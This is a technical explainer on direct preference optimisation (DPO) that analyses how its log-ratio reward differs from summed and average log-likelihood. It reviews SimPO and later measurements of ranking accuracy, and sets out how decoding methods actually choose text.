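# The mismatch between DPO's implicit reward and the likelihood a language model generates from

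## Background: how DPO trains a model and how the model then writes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example has a prompt, two answers and a label showing which one a judge preferred, and training shifts the model towards the preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. DPO drops both steps and computes a reward from the language model's own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen earlier copy of the model.

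The finished model doesn't use the frozen copy when it answers a user. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes this as a mismatch between training and generation, because one answer can have a higher reward under DPO than another and still be less likely. The paper proposes an objective that rewards likelihood directly. To judge that claim, we need to know fairly exactly which quantity DPO raises and which quantity a model generates from.

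### Token probabilities and the likelihood of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given a prompt and any part of the answer already written, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against the phrase "predict the next best word" because the model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and picking one is a separate decision.

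The probability of a complete answer follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, |y| for its number of tokens and π_θ for the model with parameters θ. Then π_θ(y|x) is the probability of the first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second given the prompt and the first, and so on up to a special end marker that closes the answer. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The summed log-likelihood of the answer is

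log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(y_1|x) + log π_θ(y_2|x, y_1) + … ,

with one term per token, and the average log-likelihood is this sum divided by |y|.

Suppose a user asks how the weather was, and the answer consists of three tokens, "Very", "wet" and the end marker, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole answer has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −1.61, −0.69 and −0.22, so the summed log-likelihood is about −2.53 and the average about −0.84. Now take a second answer of six tokens, each with probability 0.5. Its probability is about 0.016, a fifth of the first answer's. Its summed log-likelihood is lower, at −4.16, but its average is higher, at −0.69, so the two measures rank the answers differently.

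No token can add a positive number to the sum of log-probabilities, so long answers tend to have low sums. Dividing by length removes that effect, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the normalised quantity is no longer strictly a probability. When two answers differ in length, the word "likelihood" therefore needs a qualifier that says whether it has been normalised.

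### Preference pairs and the penalised reward

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the resulting model is the starting point for preference training, and a second, frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the textbook version, the fine-tuned model writes both answers and people choose between them. Collecting labels is expensive, so researchers often reuse public data. Rafailov and colleagues trained their dialogue model on a dataset of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an unknown language model and a label for the one a person preferred. The great majority of such datasets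 record a single rater's choice or only the majority's, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), so they don't distinguish a near tie from a near-unanimous preference.

To get from labels to numbers, both RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring answer y_1 to answer y_2 is

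p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = exp r(x, y_1) / (exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2)) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on that slack.

RLHF fits a reward network to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). It then trains the language model to maximise

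(average of r(x, y) over answers y that π_θ generates) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same generated answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training text, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference. Because text comes in discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, so they have usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that has to generate fresh text throughout training.

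### The derivation of the DPO loss

The penalised problem has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt. The task is to choose a distribution π over answers that maximises the average of r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into minimising the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β,

which is the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That divisor is positive for every answer the reference can produce, but its values do not add up to one over all answers. Call their total Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

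π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is π = π*. In words, the best model under the penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), and the whole rescaled.

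This result predates DPO, and on its own it is hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that anyone could write to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels:

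p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

The cancellation can be seen in a toy case where a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The reweighted values are 0.5 · e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5, so Z ≈ 1.86, and the optimal model gives A probability 0.73 and B probability 0.27. The log-ratios are log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) ≈ −0.62. Each is lower than its reward by log Z ≈ 0.62, so the log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

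The last step puts the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and fits it to the labels as one would fit a reward model. Define the log-ratio reward

r̂(x, y) = β (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)).

The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The log-ratio reward is DPO's implicit reward, implicit because no separate network produces it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution costs no generality. As long as π_ref gives every answer some probability, any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, is the log-ratio reward of exactly one model. The equivalence with RLHF concerns the exact optimum under true preference rates, though. A finite list of single labels and a short run of gradient descent carry no such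 guarantee.

For each pair, DPO needs only four summed log-likelihoods, those of y_w and y_l under the trained model and under the reference, and the loss function in the paper's appendix is a few lines of code. DPO does not divide by length. When training begins from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step then pushes log π_θ(y_w|x) up and log π_θ(y_l|x) down, with a weight of β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). The logistic factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the implicit reward of y_w exceeds that of y_l by 2, so pairs that already have a large margin have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder objective without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In one of their samples, the summary of a forum post is little more than the word "when" repeated.

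In the penalised objective, the constant β controls how close the optimum stays to the reference model. As β grows without limit the optimum becomes the reference model, and as β goes to zero it becomes pure reward maximisation (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*). In the toy case, answer A has a probability of only 0.55 at β = 5 but more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1. In the loss, the same β converts log-ratios into rewards. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, a reward margin of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10, so the odds of y_w against y_l must rise to about 22,000 times their value under the reference. With β = 0.5, the paper's setting for summaries of Reddit posts, a factor of about 7.4 is enough. If the whole 22,000-fold change fell on one answer of 200 tokens, it would average only 0.05 in log-probability per token.

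### How the trained model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time. The model computes its distribution over the next token, a decoding method picks a token, and the program appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the end marker appears or the text reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. It may not produce the most probable answer, because a likely first token can lead only to unlikely continuations, and greedy text tends to fall into repetitive loops. The method is still widely used. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions its use in Google's report on its Gemini models and in the standard programming interfaces to language models.

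Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, so sampling token by token produces each complete answer with exactly the probability π_θ(y|x). Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution. At T = 0.5, for example, token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten the distribution towards uniform. Deployed chat systems commonly combine temperature with top-p truncation, which keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as are needed to reach a total probability such as 0.9.

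Beam search builds several partial answers at once. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, scores the results by their log-likelihood so far, and keeps the best few. At the end it returns the complete answer with the highest score, which many versions adjust for length. It works well for tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output, but badly for open-ended writing, where the highest-scoring text is often short or repetitive. Aboulalaâ describes it as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems as of 2026.

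All three methods use probabilities from π_θ. None of them uses the reference model, so deleting it after training would not change any answer.

### Measures and benchmarks

Researchers check preference training either by scoring a fixed set of preference pairs or by having someone judge what the model writes.

Reward accuracy is the share of fixed pairs in which y_w has the higher implicit reward, which for DPO means a positive reward margin. Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives y_w the higher likelihood, without reference to the reference model. Chen and colleagues, who call the second measure "ranking accuracy", report it for both summed and average log-likelihoods, because preferred answers are usually longer and their length lowers the sum. They use it to study what preference training does inside the model and do not recommend it as a measure of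 the model's quality. Both accuracies are off-policy when the answers in the pairs did not come from the current model.

Win rate is on-policy because it is measured on text the model itself generates. The model answers a set of prompts, a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. The decoding method therefore affects the result. On Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate of about 61% for DPO against human-written summaries at temperature 0, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature, and PPO's win rate fell much more steeply than DPO's as the temperature rose. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human raters 67% to 70% of the time on one set of comparisons, depending on the wording of its instructions, while the humans agreed with one another 65% of the time.

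Many of the win rates in the DPO literature come from two benchmarks, and Gorbatovski and colleagues still reported both in 2026. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, consists of 805 instructions, and the same version of GPT-4 Turbo provides the baseline answers and acts as the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

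Judges of this kind favour longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. On this measure, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

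*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts, many of them technical. An automated pipeline selected them from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, once in each order to offset any bias towards the first position. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate.

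## The two rankings and how often they disagree

SimPO starts from the observation that DPO's implicit reward and the trained model's likelihood can rank a pair's answers differently. This section covers exactly what the paper claims, how the two rankings can differ, and how often they do in real models.

### The argument in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues object to the log-ratio reward that DPO trains on for two reasons. It requires a reference model, which uses memory and computing time, and it differs from the quantity that guides generation, which they describe as "approximately the average log likelihood" of the answer under the trained model. A pair can have its rewards in the right order while y_w still has the lower average log-likelihood. In their experiments, roughly half of the training pairs failed to get the right order on that measure. They hypothesise that this mismatch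 makes the generated text worse than it could be. They therefore use the average log-likelihood itself as the reward, so that training enforces the order they take generation to follow.

Some of these steps are better established than others. The reference model plays no part in generation. We can show by arithmetic that the two rankings can differ, and we can count how often they do. The claim that average log-likelihood guides generation is an approximation, and the claim that the mismatch makes the generated text worse is explicitly a hypothesis. The arithmetic and the counts come first because if the two rankings almost always agreed, the rest of the argument would have little to explain.

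The scores also differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The log-ratio reward subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, and it sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, whereas the average log-likelihood divides that sum by the number of tokens. An argument based on the absence of the reference model applies only to the first difference. Removing the reference from DPO's reward leaves β times the *summed* log-likelihood.

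Meng and colleagues reject the sum for a different reason. When y_w is the longer answer, a model trained on the sum has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to make up for their length, and they expect this to damage its output. They add that beam search and multiple-choice tests commonly rank options by the average. In their conference slides, they attribute the discrepancy to the reference model alone, and introduce length normalisation afterwards to prevent the model from exploiting length. SimPO's reward therefore rests on separate arguments for removing the reference model and for normalising by length, and any count of disagreements between DPO's reward and the average log-likelihood mixes the effects of the two changes.

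Averaging log-likelihood over tokens can by itself make the two rankings disagree. Suppose the reference model gives both answers a summed log-likelihood of −100, y_w has 50 tokens and y_l has 100. Training moves the sums to −98 for y_w and −102 for y_l. The log-ratio reward and the summed log-likelihood both favour y_w. The per-token averages are −1.96 for y_w and −1.02 for y_l, so the average favours y_l by a wide margin. Removing the reference model from the objective would not fix this disagreement, because the reference model gives both answers the same summed log-likelihood.

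### Splitting the reward margin

The effect of the reference model becomes visible when one regroups the four log-likelihoods in the DPO loss, as Chen and colleagues do. The reward margin is

β · [ (log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)) + (log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)) ].

The left-hand difference is the trained model's log-ratio between the two answers. It is positive exactly when that model gives y_w the higher summed log-likelihood. The right-hand difference is the reference gap, which is fixed before training and is positive when the reference model gives y_l the higher likelihood. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of these two differences.

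If the reference gap is zero, the reward and the summed log-likelihood always agree. If it is positive and the model's own log-ratio is below zero but above minus the gap, the reward favours y_w while the likelihood favours y_l. If the gap is negative, the reference model already favours y_w. When training shrinks that lead without erasing it, the reward favours y_l while the likelihood still favours y_w.

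Take a pair with β = 0.1, where the preferred answer is the longer one and the reference model finds it harder to predict:

| | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 120 | 80 |
| Summed log-likelihood, reference model | −150 | −72 |
| Summed log-likelihood, after training | −144 | −84 |
| Log-ratio reward | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Average log-likelihood, reference model | −1.25 | −0.90 |
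| Average log-likelihood, after training | −1.20 | −1.05 |

DPO training has made the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, as intended. The reward margin is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, and the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.15. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin corresponds to an 86% probability of the labeled preference.

Yet the dispreferred answer is still likelier on both measures. Its average log-likelihood is higher by 0.15, and its summed log-likelihood is higher by 60, so the model would produce that exact text about 10^26 times as often as the preferred one. The implicit reward favors the preferred answer because it measures change from the reference model, which favored the dispreferred answer by 78. Adding the model's own log-ratio of −60 to that gap gives 18, and one tenth of 18 is the reward margin of 1.8. Every measure has moved in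 the preferred answer's favor, but that answer started far behind in likelihood.

The loss constrains the order by average log-likelihood less than the order by sum. Suppose training had instead made both answers less likely, taking y_w from −150 to −186 and y_l from −72 to −126. The log-ratios would be −36 and −54, the reward margin again 1.8 and the loss again 0.15. But the averages would now be −1.55 and −1.575, putting the preferred answer slightly ahead. Two models with the same DPO loss on a pair can therefore rank its answers differently by average. A correct ranking could plausibly arise this way, since Chen and colleagues cite several papers in which DPO lowered the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred answers.

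### How far the loss must fall

Chen and colleagues give an exact threshold for the summed log-likelihood in their Theorem 4.1. If the reference gap of a pair is c, the trained model gives y_w at least as high a likelihood as y_l if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc).

To prove this, let d be the model's own log-ratio, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x). By the decomposition, the loss is −log σ(β(d + c)). Since −log σ(z) strictly decreases as z increases, the loss is at most −log σ(βc) exactly when β(d + c) ≥ βc. Because β is positive, this is equivalent to d ≥ 0, meaning the model assigns y_w at least as high a likelihood as y_l.

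The theorem restates the decomposition as a threshold on the loss. With β = 0.1 and no reference gap, the threshold is the starting loss of 0.69, so any progress puts the pair in the right order. The loss has to fall to 0.31 with a gap of 10, 0.05 with a gap of 30, and about 0.007 with a gap of 50. In the worked example, where the gap is 78, the summed order flips only when the loss falls to −log σ(7.8), or about 0.0004. A loss of 0.15 is still far above that threshold, even though it looks as if the model has mostly learned the pair.

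The DPO gradient also shrinks before the model reverses the pair's order. In the example, the logistic factor that weights the pair in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.14 by the time the margin is 1.8. At the flipping point it would be 0.0004, about 1,200 times smaller than at the start. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In its illustration, β is 1, the reference gap is 3 and the model's log-ratio has climbed from −3 to −1. The pair is still in the wrong order, but its weight is down to 0.12. If the reference model had ordered the pair correctly, the weight would stay above 0.5 for as long as the trained model had it in the wrong order.

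A smaller β weakens this effect. At β = 0.01, the loss in the worked example would only have to fall to 0.38 for the ranking to flip, and the weight at that point would still be 0.31. But whatever the value of β, training has to shift the two log-likelihoods by 78 relative to each other. β only determines how much the loss still pushes them as they shift.

Proposition 2.6 in the same paper covers the easy case, and Chen and colleagues label it a sanity check. If the reference model already gives y_w at least as high a likelihood as y_l, and the DPO loss on the pair is at most 0.6, then the trained model ranks the pair correctly. This follows from the theorem, because a reference gap of zero or less makes the threshold at least log 2, or about 0.69. A loss under log 2 means that the model favours y_w over y_l more strongly than the reference did, and the reference did not favour y_l. Chen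 and colleagues don't make much of the result, because real reference models start with many pairs in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, the usual preparation for DPO, but this did not significantly raise likelihood ranking accuracy either. They find this unsurprising, since a model trained only on the preferred answers learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones.

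Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, has the same problem. It trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, 1/(2τ), where τ is a constant. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference gap is larger than this target, a model with zero loss on the pair must still give y_l the higher likelihood.

### Counts from 2024

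Meng and colleagues measured how often the two rankings disagree in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and GPT-4-rated answers from a range of language models. Using a model trained with DPO on this dataset, they checked whether the log-ratio reward and the average log-likelihood each favoured y_w in each training pair. Among the pairs that the reward ranked correctly, the average log-likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly.

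Later papers often quote this result as "about 50%", but the figure in the table is a share of only the pairs with a positive reward margin. Yuan and colleagues restate it as about 50% agreement between the two orderings, which is a slightly different quantity because two orderings also agree when both are wrong. The result is striking on either reading, because DPO has succeeded on these training pairs by its own measure, yet the average log-likelihood favours the preferred answer in little more than half of them.

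The table doesn't show whether DPO improved the likelihood ranking, worsened it or left it unchanged. Answering that requires the same measurement before and after preference training, which Chen and colleagues made for several open models. Their main comparison uses the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with answer pairs that several people judged independently. They tested four preference-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters: Zephyr and Tulu 2, both trained with DPO, and the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, both trained with RLHF. The likelihood ranking accuracy was 53% to 54% by average log-likelihood and 40% to 42% by summed log-likelihood. Both ranges are far below the accuracy they calculate for a model that optimised its objective perfectly.

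The appendix has figures for the corresponding models without preference training. For Zephyr and Tulu 2 these are the supervised fine-tuned versions, and for Llama 2 and Gemma the pretrained ones. (The appendix figures for the tuned Gemma differ a little from those in the main comparison.)

| Model | Averaged, before | Averaged, after | Summed, before | Summed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 54.5% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
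| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 53.2% | 53.4% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama 2 7B (RLHF) | 53.0% | 53.4% | 42.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 53.6% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 39.1% |

Preference training changed the percentages for the two DPO models by at most 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples per dataset, which gives a percentage near 50 a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these changes are too small to interpret.

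The RLHF models show the same low accuracies as the DPO models, so the pattern isn't specific to DPO's loss. Both methods penalize moving away from a reference model, and both start from a model that already had many pairs in the wrong order.

A summed accuracy of 40% is probably due to answer length rather than a learned preference for bad answers. Length lowers the sum, and preferred answers tend to be longer. If y_w were the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and the shorter answer always had the higher sum, accuracy would be 40% regardless of how well the model could distinguish good answers from bad ones. Accuracy also varies little across models, which is consistent with this explanation. On AlpacaFarm, all fourteen models in the appendix have summed accuracies between 39.1% and 42.1%. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scores 40.2%, within two points of the best.

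The effect is larger in Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit comments in which the preferred comment was posted later and still collected more upvotes. Summed accuracy on its test data is between 23% and 25% for every model. Averaging raises it to between 41% and 45%, still below chance, so dividing by length doesn't fully correct the tendency to rank the dispreferred comment higher.

Ranking accuracy depends heavily on which answers are compared. On a synthetic set of instructions and answers, most of the models rank 88% to 95% of pairs correctly by average log-likelihood, including several without any preference training. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model had to put all four answers to a prompt in exactly the right order. Random ordering would succeed one time in 24, or 4.2%. By average log-likelihood, Zephyr's supervised fine-tuned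 version succeeded 2.7% of the time, and its DPO version, which had trained on UltraFeedback, succeeded 3.5% of the time.

### Few wrong rankings change during training

Released models differ in data and training recipe, so Chen and colleagues also ran DPO themselves and tracked individual pairs during training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds each. They then sorted a sample of 1,000 training pairs into four groups, by whether the reference model ranked the two responses correctly by summed log-probability and whether the model being trained did.

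The detailed results come from one Pythia run of five passes over the data. The loss fell and the reward margin grew throughout, except among pairs that went from the right order to the wrong one. At the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly. Accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. A plot of each pair's loss against its reference gap showed that most pairs in the right order were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

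In one of the pairs with the largest reference gaps, a user who has been asking about VPN services says that they will look up some reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice on comparing providers, and the dispreferred reply is "You're welcome." The gap is 457.6. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10^−20 before the paragraph became the more likely reply. At the best checkpoints the loss averaged 3.05, well above its starting value of 0.69, so training had widened the gap. In another pair, with a gap of 423.4, the preferred reply lists about two dozen bath toys and the dispreferred reply is a short paragraph about one.

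Most of a gap that size comes from length, so not every uncorrected pair is a preference that the model failed to learn. The experiment is good evidence that DPO mostly preserves the ranking by summed log-likelihood. It is much weaker evidence about the average log-likelihood, which SimPO's argument relies on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment uses a single dataset, though the theorem gives some reason to expect the same result on others.

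### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has repeated these counts, but mostly on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so it adds evidence from newer training runs more than from larger models. Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for one pass over UltraFeedback. The resulting model gave y_w the higher summed log-likelihood in 55.9% of held-out pairs. That is better than the 40% to 42% on AlpacaFarm, but the results are only loosely comparable because the pairs are different.

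In the same paper, Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of the reference gap more directly by changing the DPO loss to treat a positive gap as zero, leaving the loss unchanged for every other pair. With the same starting model, data and settings, the accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of y_w instead raised it only to 56.3%. So the reference gap does make the likelihood ranking less accurate, as the decomposition predicts, but removing positive gaps still left about 40% of pairs in the wrong order. Saturation of the loss is unlikely to fully explain the remaining errors in this experiment. With β at 0.01, the weight on a pair declines slowly, and a single pass at a low learning rate may not move the log-likelihoods far enough.

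Yuan and colleagues found that a better reference model reduced the problem but did not remove it. They computed the summed reference gap on the UltraFeedback training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B: pretrained, supervised fine-tuned and trained with SimPO. The stronger versions favoured y_l less often, but even the SimPO-trained one did so on about 45% of pairs.

That figure also means that a model trained with SimPO ranks only about 55% of its training pairs correctly by *summed* log-likelihood, roughly the same as the DPO model on held-out pairs. SimPO never trains on the sum, so this doesn't mean it failed at its own objective. But a claim that either method has fixed "the likelihood ranking" means little unless it specifies which likelihood was used.

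*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports higher ranking accuracies. On UltraFeedback pairs with familiar prompts and answers from familiar models, its DPO models scored between 65% and 82%, and its SimPO models between 78% and 84%. These results are hard to compare with the others because it is unclear which score each figure is based on. The paper defines ranking accuracy by the unnormalised likelihood, but its analysis uses each method's own transformed likelihood and treats the two as interchangeable. For SimPO they are not, because dividing by length can reverse the order. For the DPO-trained Llama 3 8B that started from the pretrained model, *AMaPO* reports 64.7%, while Yuan and colleagues found 55.9%. A different choice of score could account for some of that difference.

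Their results on RM-Bench, a test made for reward models, reveal more about what drives the rankings. RM-Bench varies the style of the two answers separately from their quality. The DPO models ranked 90% to 92% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer had the better style, 55% to 59% when the styles were equal, and 13% to 19% when the preferred answer had the worse style. The SimPO models did somewhat better on the last group, at 18% to 24%, and somewhat worse on the first. Both methods had an overall accuracy in the mid-fifties, an average that can hide how much a model's accuracy depends on style.

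## Whether average log-likelihood governs generation

SimPO rewards the average log-likelihood because Meng and colleagues take it to be roughly the quantity that guides generation. *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) later makes the stronger claim that a model generates a sequence that approximately maximises its average log-likelihood. In the multiple-choice tests that Meng and colleagues cite in support, a program compares the likelihoods of supplied options and the model generates no text, so whether average log-likelihood guides generation depends on what decoders do.

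### The two measures under each decoder

Take two possible answers to the same prompt, one with 200 tokens averaging −1.0 and one with 100 tokens averaging −1.2.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 100 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Summed log-likelihood | −200 | −120 |
| Beam-search score, length exponent 0.6 | −8.3 | −7.6 |
| Beam-search score, length exponent 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

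A has the higher average log-likelihood, but sampling at temperature 1 favours B by 80 nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms, and a lead of one nat means a probability about 2.72 times as high. A lead of 80 nats makes B about 5 × 10^34 times as likely as A. For this decoder, the summed log-likelihood rather than the average is the correct measure of how often a given answer appears.

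At a temperature T other than 1, the sampler raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. An answer's probability is still the product of its token probabilities, with no adjustment for length. But the rescaling depends on the text written so far, so the ranking of whole answers can change. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show this with a two-token example, given here with slightly different numbers. A model can write only "ab", "ba" or "bb", with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. At temperature 1 it writes "ab" most often. The first token is "a" with probability 0.4 and "b" with probability 0.6, and a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.31 and 0.69. After the same adjustment to the second token, "ba" has a probability of 0.39 and "ab" only 0.31. The answers are equally long, so the sum and the average of the original log-likelihoods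 both rank "ab" first, but at temperature 0.5 the model writes "ba" most often.

Greedy decoding takes this to its limit. It picks "b", then "a", and writes "ba" every time, although "ab" has the higher average.

Top-p truncation can exclude an answer because of a single token. Suppose an answer has 199 tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.001. Its average log-likelihood is about −0.14, far above that of A or B. If more likely tokens make up the permitted 90% of probability at that position, the decoder can never generate the answer.

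The premise has real support in beam search, though chat systems have largely given up that method. While the search runs, the partial answers it compares usually have the same length, so the sum and the average rank them the same way. Length matters once the search compares finished answers of different lengths. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the summed log-likelihood by the length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. Only an exponent of 1 gives the average. In the example, A wins for exponents above about 0.74 and B wins below that, so two ordinary settings of the same decoder rank the answers differently. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) reports that the beam search in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, also normalises by length.

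Any gains SimPO made on its chat benchmarks came with decoders that never compute an answer's average log-likelihood. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7 for the Mistral model they fine-tuned themselves, 0.5 for the ready-made Mistral-Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 models. They took the two Mistral temperatures from earlier releases. For Llama 3, they tried five temperatures between 0.1 and 0.9 on a DPO-trained model, chose 0.9 and used it for every method. On Arena-Hard, they used greedy decoding.

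### Sampling in proportion to the average

Average log-likelihood might govern generation if a decoder were built to follow it. Chen and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood, so they doubt that ranking accuracy by average log-likelihood means much in practice.

The difficulty is partly technical. The exponential of the average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and these means do not add up to one over all answers. Nor do they split into one factor per token that a decoder could apply as it writes. There is a way around this. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change to a draft and accepts or rejects it. It needs only the ratio between two drafts' scores, so it could in principle work with a length-normalised score. (Their own target is the summed likelihood raised to a power.)

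The larger problem is that almost every draw would be gibberish. Dividing a log-likelihood by 200 has the same effect as taking the 200th root of the probability, which flattens nearly all the differences between answers. A would get a weight of 0.37 and B a weight of 0.30. A string of random tokens averaging −15 would get only about a millionth of A's weight, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^940 strings of that length. Getting readable text would require multiplying the average by roughly the answer's length, which undoes the division.

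### What a fixed pair says about samples

Even the correct measure is a poor guide to what a model will write. B's probability is about 10^−52 and A's about 10^−87, so in practice neither will ever appear. The 80-nat difference between them is real, but it has almost no bearing on what users see, which depends on how the model spreads its probability over an enormous number of other answers.

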